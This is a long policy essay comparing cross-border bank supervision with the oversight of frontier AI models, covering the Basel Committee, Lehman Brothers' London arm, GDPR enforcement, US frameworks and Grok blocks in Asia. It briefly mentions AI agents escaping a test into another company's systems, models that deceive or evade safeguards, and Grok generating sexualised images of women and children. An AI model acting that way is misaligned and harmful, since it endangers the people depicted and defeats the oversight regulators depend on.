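# Coordinating many regulators over AI systems that cross borders: what banking supervision shows

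## Why one AI system falls under many regulators

Cross-border supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) divides oversight among public authorities in different countries that have a claim over the same AI model or company. A company may train a model in one country, run it on computers in a second and sell access to it in a hundred others. No treaty settles which government checks what. Governments have passed their own laws or made their own agreements with companies, so their claims overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

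Bank supervisors have dealt with the same difficulty since 1974, when the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank, disrupted currency markets well beyond Germany. Their arrangements have failed several times since, and each time officials have repaired them and recorded what went wrong. Banking is therefore a good source of evidence on how regulators behave when they supervise the same firm.

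### One model in four places

In an ordinary case, a company in San Francisco might train a model and run it in a data centre in Ireland. A software firm in Munich might then adapt the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer in São Paulo might use that tool.

The San Francisco company is a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The *home authority*, the regulator of the country where a bank or AI developer has its headquarters, has the first claim to regulate the company. For OpenAI, that is an American regulator. Home officials can most easily question the engineers, read the internal test results and try unreleased versions.

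Irish authorities become involved at the hosting stage. The data protection regulator can claim authority over any personal data the machines handle, the cybersecurity agency can claim it over the security of the site, and a court could order the operator to hand over records. None of them helped check how the company trained the model.

The Munich firm then trains the model further on a smaller set of job applications, and the result may behave differently from the model that American officials saw. Chee (2026), in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, explains that the EU's AI Act covers the development, distribution and use of AI systems in every member state. The Act treats ranking job applicants as a high-risk use, so a German authority will be able to demand documents from the firm and order the tool off the market once the high-risk rules apply. According to Mills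 (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, the EU agreed in July to postpone the deadlines for those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission has a separate claim to regulate the San Francisco company, because that company supplies a general-purpose model to the European market.

If the tool unfairly turns down applicants in São Paulo, they will complain to Brazilian labour, consumer or data protection regulators. Each of these is a *host authority*, a regulator in a country where a foreign bank operates or a foreign AI system is used. The British regulator that supervises a German bank's London office is also a host authority. Host authorities tend to learn of the harm first but have the least access to its cause. Brazilian officials can fine the employer or block the tool, but they have to ask others whether the fault lay in San Francisco or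 in Munich.

If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the employer in São Paulo could run a copy on its own machines, and the home authority could not switch it off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work only at certain chokepoints.

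Information is divided among regulators along the same lines. An *incident report* is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, such as a developer's notice that its software agents escaped a test and entered another company's computers. A report filed in California does not automatically reach regulators in Dublin, Munich or Brasília.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

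| Jurisdiction | Who oversees frontier AI |
|---|---|
| US federal bodies | The Commerce Department runs voluntary reviews of new models; a White House task force coordinates policy |
| US states | California enforces a law on safety frameworks and incident reports; similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027 |
| European Union | The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models; national authorities oversee particular uses |
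| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers; existing regulators cover their own sectors |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration enforces rules on data, content labels and the protection of minors |

The American rows matter most to other countries because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States. They are also the hardest to state precisely. Under the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an order of 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*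 (Curi, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department manages the reviews and had already reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

How voluntary the framework is remains disputed. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats it as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework when Conner wrote in October, and it was unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a host authority that wants to test an American model before release will have to go through the US government.

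President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which soon told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised the task force that they will hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. These pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

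This may change soon. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, told Curi that it might divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress that would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so an American developer would still answer to both state and federal governments, as well as any foreign authorities.

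The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws already have some force, but California's maximum penalty, which Mills puts at $1 million, is small for a frontier developer. California may have more influence through the example it sets. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices in carrying out its law to affect AI governance around the world.

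Britain's institute can test a model but cannot forbid its release. China's regulator does punish companies. Mills reports that it sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling this year, and that in September it published a framework extending oversight to AI agents and open-source models.

### What a bank supervisor does

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. It can fail because borrowers do not repay, or because too many depositors want their cash at once. A bank supervisor is the public body that tries to catch either problem early. It licenses banks, reads their accounts, sends in inspectors, orders changes and, as a last resort, closes a bank or has another authority close it.

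Much of a bank supervisor's work concerns capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's does. An international agreement of 1988 set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk. A bank with $100 billion of loans at full weight needs $8 billion of capital. Its owners would bear all of a $5 billion loss, but $2 billion of a $10 billion loss would fall on depositors, other creditors or the state. The supervisor has to check beforehand that the bank really has the $8 billion, and it cannot rely on the bank's word alone. AI regulators face a similar task when a developer says its own model is safe and other people would suffer if the developer were wrong.

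A second country complicates this, and how much depends on the legal form of the foreign office. A *branch* is legally part of its foreign parent. American officials can inspect Deutsche Bank's New York branch, but the capital behind it belongs to a company in Frankfurt. A *subsidiary* is a separate company under local law. British officials can check the capital of Santander UK, a British company with a Spanish owner, but financial trouble at the parent could still harm it.

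Supervisors first tried to divide these duties in 1975, in a paper later known as the Concordat. The home authority took the main responsibility for a branch's solvency, and the host authority took it for a subsidiary's. Host authorities also monitored whether branches and subsidiaries had enough cash from day to day. But a group can arrange its companies so that no authority sees enough of them, as the Bank of Credit and Commerce International did before authorities closed it in 1991. *Consolidated supervision* is meant to prevent that by having one authority oversee the whole group worldwide, as the Federal Reserve does when it examines Citigroup's foreign and American businesses together.

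Authorities have developed other ways to share a firm, and proposals for AI borrow from most of them:

- A *supervisory college* is a standing group of the authorities that oversee parts of one firm. Santander's brings the European Central Bank together with supervisors from countries where the group has subsidiaries.
- *Ring-fencing* is a host's requirement that a foreign firm keep assets, staff or controls inside its territory. The United States makes the largest foreign banks put their American subsidiaries under an American holding company with its own capital.
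- *Mutual recognition* is one authority's acceptance of another's checks in place of its own. A bank with a licence from one EU country can open branches in the others without applying for a new one.

### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

Two international bodies coordinate this work, and neither can give a bank an order.

The older body is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors from ten leading economies set up at the end of 1974. It first met in February 1975. According to its *Organisation and governance*, it now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors, including the Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China. Russia's central bank is still listed as a member but has lost access to meetings.

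Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It decides by consensus. Members promise to write its standards into their own law on an agreed timetable and to let others review how well they have done so, but the Committee cannot inspect or fine a bank, or overrule a national supervisor. It is also not a legal person, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*.

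The Basel Committee's standards are *soft law*, meaning they have no legal force and states carry them out through their own laws. The 8% capital minimum is the classic example. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes the method as indirect, because the Committee agrees on guidelines and encourages its members to enforce them with whatever powers they have at home. Countries have adopted the standards more widely than their legal status would suggest. By the Committee's own account, virtually every country with active international banks introduced the 1988 rules, including many that had no seat on the Committee. However, a country that adopts a rule may not enforce it.

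The Committee also uses *peer review*, in which officials from other countries inspect one country's rules and supervision. Between 2012 and 2016, it reviewed how every member jurisdiction had implemented the Committee's risk-based capital rules.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider remit. The G20 governments created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate national authorities and the bodies that set standards for banks, insurers and securities markets. Its members include finance ministries as well as central banks and regulators. The FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* lists 25 member jurisdictions, plus institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, and a staff of only 40, most of them on loan from member authorities. The FSB looks for weak points in the financial system, sets guidelines for supervisory colleges and runs its own peer reviews.

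Unlike the Basel Committee, the FSB has a legal form, as a non-profit association under Swiss law, but this gives it no power over its members. Like the Committee's members, they decide by consensus, and the FSB's charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Financial Stability Board, 2012). A member that breaks its promises risks a critical report and some embarrassment in front of the others.

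### Matching banks to AI

| In banking | In AI | What the host authority can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Parent bank | Developer | Very little without the home authority's help |
| Branch | Remote access to a model that the developer runs abroad | Local users and local staff; it can also block access |
| Subsidiary | Model hosted locally, by the developer's local company or by someone who downloaded the weights | The local operator, its machines and its copy of the model |

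Remote access to an AI model resembles a bank branch because it depends entirely on the parent company. The developer can change or withdraw the model overnight, and users in the host country have to accept the result. A locally hosted copy is more like a subsidiary because it keeps running if the developer goes bankrupt or its government orders a shutdown, and it gives local officials something to inspect. The analogy is loose, partly because a bank can't be downloaded the way a model can.

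### Five views and five questions

People who accept that many authorities have a claim to regulate an AI system still disagree about who should lead. Some would give the main role to the developer's home country, which has the best access to the developer. Others want each country where people use the system to set and enforce its own conditions. Supporters of the Basel approach would have national regulators agree on common standards and apply them at home, while a more ambitious group wants a single international supervisor. A fifth view is that banking is the wrong model for AI.

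The banking record bears on five questions that divide them:

1. Do home authorities warn others before they act? If they do not, host countries have good reason to want controls of their own.
2. Does anyone oversee the whole of a firm that spreads across countries? The case for a single supervisor is strongest where nobody does.
3. Who bears the losses when harm crosses a border? A government that expects to pay will not readily leave the checking to another.
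4. Does peer review change what governments do? Common standards without legal force depend heavily on it.
5. Do several agencies in one country catch more, or miss more? The United States has several for banks and may soon have several for AI.

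## The case for supervision by the developer's home country

The case for putting the home authority in charge starts with the period before a model's release, when the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or shelve it. The home authority is often the only regulator that can make the company cooperate at that stage, because its country's courts have jurisdiction over the staff, the offices and the unreleased model. A Brazilian regulator can ask for access to the model, but the developer can refuse and keep the model out of Brazil.

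Supporters add that too few people can do the checking. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way will be the scarcest resource, and companies employ more and more of them. If 30 countries each took a month in turn to test a new model before its release, it would come out two and a half years late. If they all tested it at the same time, each would need its own specialists in hacking and biological weapons, and each would hold access worth stealing. The same article warns that even a single American testing body would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

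A developer's home government may also have better access to relevant classified information. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argued that federal testers have expertise, resources and access to classified systems that no American state can match. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was objecting to technical reviews by US states and did not discuss foreign regulators. Most foreign regulators would have the same disadvantages, though, since few governments have weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies comparable to those of the US.

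Bank supervisors worried about duplication too. Blunden (1977), in *International co-operation in banking supervision*, recalled that the Basel Committee had considered a separate international system for reporting trouble at banks. It rejected the idea, partly because such a system would wastefully repeat what national supervisors already did, and chose to divide the work among those supervisors.

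### How the Concordat divided the work

The Committee finished the Concordat in September 1975 but did not publish it until March 1981 (reprinted in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking*, 1981). Its basic aim was to ensure that no foreign banking establishment escaped supervision. The Committee admitted it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every case, so it offered guidelines based largely on what each authority could see.

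Host authorities monitored liquidity, a bank's ability to make its payments when they are due, because foreign offices rely on local money markets and only local officials can follow their cash continuously. The home authority took the lead in supervising a branch's solvency, whether its assets exceed its debts, because a branch has no solvency separate from its parent's.

The Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) replaced the first version. By then the central bank governors had accepted that nobody could judge a bank without examining its business worldwide. The revision therefore added consolidated supervision and gave the home authority a larger role. It made the home and host authorities jointly responsible for a subsidiary's solvency, which had been mainly the host's responsibility, because a failing subsidiary could drag down its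 parent.

| Type of office | Solvency | Liquidity | Foreign exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Mainly home | Mainly host | Joint |
| Subsidiary | Joint | Mainly host | Joint |
| Joint venture | Mainly the country of incorporation | Mainly the country of incorporation | Joint |

A joint venture here is a local bank controlled by two or more parent institutions, most of them foreign. Because several home authorities were involved, the Committee thought it practical for the country of incorporation to lead, though if one parent dominated, its home authority might share the solvency work. The home authority monitors how the bank tracks the whole group's foreign exchange exposure, while the host monitors local positions. Even where the host leads on liquidity, the home authority has to look at the group's overall liquidity position.

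Home-country supervision works only if information crosses the border. The 1975 Basel Concordat recommended that host authorities let home authorities see reports and send inspectors, or carry out inspections on their behalf. Bank secrecy laws often prevented this, and the 1983 revision still listed them as an obstacle. With AI, much of the missing information has to go from the home country to the host, because the test results are in the developer's home country and host authorities cannot see them.

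The 1983 text also covers inadequate supervision by either authority. If the host's supervision is inadequate, the home authority should extend its own as far as it can, or discourage the bank from keeping the office open. If the home authority's supervision is inadequate or non-existent, the host should discourage the office or forbid it where the law allows. Or it can impose specific conditions on how the office does business. The Basel Committee still lists these guidelines as current.

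The division carries over to AI fairly well. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon is much the same in every country, just as a branch shares its parent's solvency, and the home authority is best placed to measure it. Whether a hiring tool treats Brazilian applicants fairly depends on Brazilian employers, data and law, so that question, like liquidity, is better suited to the host authority. But the Concordat supports home leadership only where the home authority supervises adequately. A host could reasonably argue that voluntary reviews under unpublished rules are inadequate, and set its own conditions.

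### What the United States does now, and three plans to go further

The American arrangement is a limited form of home supervision. Under the White House order of 2 June, federal agencies measure a model's hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. A developer can ask them whether a model still under development crosses the threshold and, if it does, can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access. The government's 30-day period comes before that limited release, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

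The order's test covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order also does not provide for sharing the results with foreign regulators. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* shares Conner's view of the arrangement, and the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June supports that view.

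On 14 July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a permanent body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

The new body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would check for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and could look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown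 among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

Hassabis suggested that the rules could cover frontier models from any country. The United States would then be the home authority for Google's models and a host authority for French or Chinese ones. He hopes the plan will lead to shared international standards, but does not explain whether the United States would accept a test already done in France.

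Bloomberg reported within days that the White House was reviewing a proposal of this kind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The SEC would oversee the new body. Fortune (2026) explained that no other federal agency has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. The three bills in Congress would instead create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

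OpenAI would also keep the main tests inside government. Its June blueprint, which Khan (2026) reviews clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that this would weaken the check most when CAISI was busiest.

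In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a US-led international forum on AI. It would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman modelled the proposal partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the global rules on aviation safety.

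In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger government powers. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. Under his proposal, outside experts would have to test large models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

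Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted this power to exist "from Day 1". The detailed proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more cautious. It gives legislators several options and leaves room for them to begin with a lighter version. One option would require the agency to go to court before it could stop a model.

| Plan | Who tests | Power to stop a release | Role of other countries |
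|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies | None in the order | None stated |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Yes, once the tests become compulsory | Might adopt shared standards later |
| OpenAI and Altman | CAISI | No | Could join a US-led forum |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Independent evaluators or a government agency | Yes, possibly through the courts | Democracies coordinate, and each keeps its own authority |

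The three chief executives agree on outside testing before release, on rules for only the most powerful models and on American leadership. They disagree mainly over who, if anyone, can refuse permission. None of them asks other countries to give up their own powers. Amodei wants compatible standards to reduce duplication for companies, but would leave each nation full authority over its own affairs. The plans lack a clear counterpart to the Concordat's rule that a home authority should tell hosts about problems at the parent that are likely to affect them.

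### Ireland and EU data protection law

European data protection law is the closest test of a lead authority in digital regulation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company that handles personal data across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Ireland is only their European base, so its officials have less access to the engineers and executives at headquarters than a regulator in the company's home country would.

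The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadline. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling. In urgent cases, another authority can act on its own territory for up to three months.

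The procedure has often been slow. On the day the GDPR took effect, campaigners complained about advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The Irish regulator announced its decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. The other authorities also thought several of the Irish regulator's drafts were too lenient, and the Board overrode those drafts.

| Case | Irish draft | Result after the Board's ruling |
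|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | A fine of €30 million to €50 million | A fine of €225 million |
| Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, 2023 | Meta could rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising | Meta could not, and its fines came to €390 million |
| Facebook data sent to the United States, 2023 | An order to suspend the transfers, with no fine | The order and a fine of €1.2 billion |

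Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, stopped waiting in July 2023 and used the urgent procedure to ban Meta's behavioural advertising temporarily. That October the Board told Ireland to extend a ban across the European Economic Area. The Irish regulator also went to court to contest the Board's instructions to widen its investigations of Meta, and lost in January 2025.

Ireland's record also has strengths. Most cross-border cases never reach the European Data Protection Board, and other authorities raised no objections to Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025. Irish investigators also compiled the files that the Board relied on for its tougher rulings.

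The EU has kept the lead authority and given it deadlines. Under a regulation it adopted in November 2025, an ordinary investigation should take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The lead authority will also have to send the other authorities a summary of the main issues early enough for them to influence the investigation. The rules apply from April 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work.

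The European experience suggests that a lead authority can save work without having the final say. The other authorities could correct its mistakes because they had votes on a board that could overrule it. No American AI regulator answers to such a board, and none of the American plans would create one.

### Legitimacy and capture

People in host countries cannot vote out the government that supervises the developer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will probably be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) describes how the withdrawal of Anthropic's models worsened European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch" over AI.

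Supporters reply that American leadership need not mean exclusive American control. Altman's forum would include government representatives and independent experts. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed at the G7 summit in June that the United States could play a lead role in setting standards. This reply is fair for standards, which countries can negotiate together, but less convincing for decisions about a particular model. A Canadian regulator that took no part in a test and cannot read the results has to trust the American verdict.

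Home-country supervision is also awkward for its American supporters because, applied consistently, it would make the Chinese government the lead supervisor of DeepSeek's models everywhere. According to PYMNTS, the executives at the summit wanted China left out of their coalition. Hassabis's plan avoids the difficulty by allowing for American tests of foreign models, but such tests are a form of host-country control.

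The other main objection is that companies may capture their regulator, so that it serves them rather than the public. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to the credit-rating business, in which bond issuers paid for their own ratings. That system lost public trust in the financial crisis of 2008. Khan finds a similar risk in OpenAI's plan, even though CAISI is a public body. Developers would help design CAISI's tests and supply some of the measurements, and many of its experts would have to come from the developers' staff. Axios points out that large companies might also welcome a costly process that they can afford and start-ups cannot.

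The replies mostly concern funding and appointments. FINRA must have more public governors than industry governors, although conflicts of interest among the public governors can still shift the board's priorities. Hassabis would add independent experts and open-source representatives, and would eventually have the body write tests that developers had not seen. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes barring industry money from the work of defining what counts as safe and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. Anthropic suggests a common fund for evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assigning evaluators to developers. Khan raises the simpler possibility that the government could test the models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

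These safeguards would make it harder for a company to buy a lenient test. They would do less to counter a government's interest in the success of its companies, which critics also suspected was behind Ireland's slow enforcement. The June order refers to enhancing "our global AI dominance". A regulator working under that policy might test carefully for threats to Americans but still be slow to stop a profitable model that mainly harmed people abroad.

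## The case for control by each country where the system is used

Supporters of host-country control begin with the people harmed when an AI system goes wrong. The rejected job applicants in São Paulo can vote against the Brazilian government but have no such power over an American regulator. Supporters also expect even a competent and honest home authority to favour its own country when interests conflict. They have a recent example from June, when Washington forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models and customers abroad lost them without any say in the decision.

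*AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026) argues that countries must be able to create, shape or govern the generative AI used on their territory, because American and Chinese systems carry their makers' political priorities. It cites China's requirement that AI-generated content reflect "socialist core values" and a July 2025 American order against "woke" AI. The American order is weaker evidence because it covers only AI used by the federal government.

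The Concordat already lets a host authority impose conditions when the home authority supervises badly. Supporters of host control want conditions in place from the start, since a host may not discover bad supervision until the firm fails. Their main evidence from banking comes from events in London in September 2008.

### Lehman Brothers' London arm

Lehman Brothers International (Europe) was the main European trading company of Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank. It was a subsidiary with its own directors and a British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), and it had more than $450 billion of assets in November 2007. But it did not control its own bank accounts. Pearson (2008), one of the accountants who took over the company when it failed, explained in *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson* that money came in and went out through accounts held by the parent,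 which each day sent the subsidiary the cash it needed for that day.

The London directors first contacted Pearson's firm, PwC, late on Saturday 13 September, when Lehman's managers still expected a rescue. At 11 p.m. on Sunday, the parent company in New York told them that it would send no more cash and was preparing to file for bankruptcy. At 7.56 the next morning, a judge put the London company into administration, the British procedure in which outsiders take charge of an insolvent firm. The administrators had no cash, so they had to borrow from an investment firm to pay the September wages. They opened accounts at the Bank of England because a commercial bank might have kept their deposits to cover Lehman's debts to it.

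The administrators also went to court to recover $8 billion that had gone to the New York treasury, according to *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal*. China Daily's *Send back $8b, Lehman Brothers Europe tells parent* (2008) reported that the American bankruptcy judge put the issue aside to deal first with the sale of Lehman businesses to Barclays. Japan's regulator had acted sooner, stopping Lehman on 15 September from taking the remaining assets out of its Japanese unit.

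Octus' *Lehman Brothers Europe Closes 17-Year Chapter as Court Ends Historic Administration* reports that the London company's administrators eventually collected £27.8 billion and paid every creditor in full. But that took years, and in the first weeks clients were telling the administrators that going without their money was doing them severe harm.

The FSA had relied heavily on the American authorities to keep the whole group sound, and had let global firms move cash around as they liked. *The Turner Review*, the FSA's 2009 study of the crisis, concluded that once a group is in trouble, the home authority may want cash to move freely to wherever the group needs it, while host authorities may want to keep it where it is. The FSA said it would be more willing to require foreign banks to set up British subsidiaries and hold more capital and cash in them. The failure of Landsbanki, an Icelandic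 bank with many British savers, also supported giving host authorities more control.

The review also warned that ring-fencing may not stop customers from rushing to withdraw their money from a healthy subsidiary if they think its parent is failing. Local assets mainly help the authorities wind the subsidiary down in an orderly way and leave more for local creditors.

### The American rule of 2014

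The United States went further than most hosts. Tarullo (2012), then a Federal Reserve governor, explained why in *Regulation of Foreign Banking Organizations*. He said that international banks "live globally" but "may well die locally", and he doubted that American supervisors could still count on foreign parent banks to support their American businesses in a crisis. American branches of foreign banks had also gone from receiving funds from their parents to supplying a net total of more than $600 billion to affiliates abroad by 2008.

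Those figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014), which sets out the final rule. It works in four steps:

1. A foreign bank with at least $50 billion of assets worldwide adds up its American assets, leaving out its branches. If these also come to $50 billion or more, it must form an American holding company. The Federal Reserve had first proposed a threshold of $10 billion.
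2. The bank puts its American subsidiaries under that company. Banks had until July 2016 to move most of them and another year for the rest.
3. The holding company meets broadly the same capital rules as an American one, and takes stress tests, which estimate its losses in a severe downturn.
4. The holding company keeps enough cash and easily sold assets in the United States to get through 30 days of stress. The branches keep enough for 14 days.

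Suppose a German bank has $70 billion of assets in American subsidiaries and $50 billion in a New York branch. If all the subsidiaries' assets count at full weight, the 8% minimum requires $5.6 billion of capital in the American holding company. The parent cannot use that capital to cover a loss in Frankfurt. The branch stays outside the holding company and relies on the parent's capital, so the Federal Reserve leaves part of the supervision to the home authority.

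The banks objected to the cost, which one estimated at $100 million to $250 million to reorganise and another $25 million to $50 million a year, before tax. They also argued that money locked up in one country cannot help in another, and that other governments might retaliate. Some asked the Federal Reserve to defer to home-country rules where these were similar to its own. Bennetts and Long (2013), in *The New Autarky?*, attacked the American and British plans as protectionist. They argued that the 2008 crisis would have been worse under such rules, and that regulators should have worked on an agreed way to close global banks.

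The Federal Reserve accepted that the rule could raise costs and reduce flexibility. But it replied that a parent company in trouble in several countries at once would have to choose which of its businesses to save, and that foreign rules are not designed to protect the American financial system. It added that American banks already faced local requirements abroad.

Evidence on the effects of the American holding company rule is mixed. *Foreign banks' asset reallocation* (Paligorova and Temesvary, 2021) compared banks that had to create a holding company, or shrink to avoid it, with banks that already had one. Branch assets grew about 27% more in the first group, while the assets covered by the rule fell by about 20%. The sample had only 14 banks, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that banks moved business to their branches, where American supervision is lighter.

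Credit Suisse, Barclays and Deutsche Bank also cut the combined assets of their American holding companies by 27% in 2017, according to *Foreign bank IHCs shed US assets in 2017*. The Bank for International Settlements' *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018) found that the foreign banks' capacity to trade American corporate and agency bonds had not suffered, despite some people's fears of damage to the bond market. The effect on lending is less clear. Paligorova and Temesvary list American loans among the assets that moved, but they did not measure whether businesses found it harder to borrow. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

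### What a host can demand from an AI developer

An AI developer has no close equivalent of bank capital, so host countries ask instead for a local representative or local storage. If those fail, the countries ask for the service to end.

The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that supply models to the European market, as well as foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. A Californian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a Munich employer therefore falls under the Act even if all its computers are in the United States. Passador and Bravi (2025), in *AI Meets Financial Regulation*, warn American banks that even indirect business in Europe could bring them under the Act. They add that large firms can probably afford to comply, but small ones may struggle.

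Under the EU's AI Act, a developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and gives them to the EU's AI Office on request. If the developer breaks the Act, the representative must resign and tell the office why. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

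A representative is a much weaker safeguard than an American holding company. It gives European officials an address and a set of documents, but the developer does not have to keep money, engineers or a working copy of the model in Europe. The fines are larger than California's, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they could be difficult to collect if the developer has no European assets.

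Local storage rules go a little further. Russia requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and in 2016 it blocked LinkedIn for failing to comply. Such rules give the host country access to records about users, but not to the model. To apply the lesson of Lehman's London arm, the host would need a working copy of the model on local machines that would keep running if access from abroad were cut off. Developers have good reason to refuse, because each extra site gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. The home government might also forbid the developer to export the model.

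The host country's remaining option is to block the service, by ordering internet providers to cut it off or pressing Apple and Google to drop the app from their local stores. Determined users can often get around a block with software that hides their location, but most people will not bother.

### DeepSeek in Italy

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, and its chatbot quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it had used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely unsatisfactory. On 30 January, it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

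By then the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, although people who had installed it could still use it at first. Anyone could also still download R1's weights. This mattered little for the regulator's purpose, because someone who runs R1 on a computer in Milan sends no data to China. But the order would have achieved almost nothing if the authority had been worried about R1 helping people with weapons.

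Italy's competition authority had more success with DeepSeek itself. In June 2025, it opened a case over the company's failure to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek, which had denied being subject to Italian law, made binding promises to improve its warnings.

### Grok in January 2026

The second case involved xAI, the American company that owns the social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok often complied and posted the results where anyone could see them. Three Asian governments responded by blocking Grok.

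| Country | Block | Stated ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Sexual deepfakes violate human rights and dignity | Access returned on 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Repeated misuse, and a reliance on users to report it | Access returned on 23 January, after new safeguards |
| Philippines | Mid-January | Risks to women and children | Access returned about a week later, after xAI promised changes |

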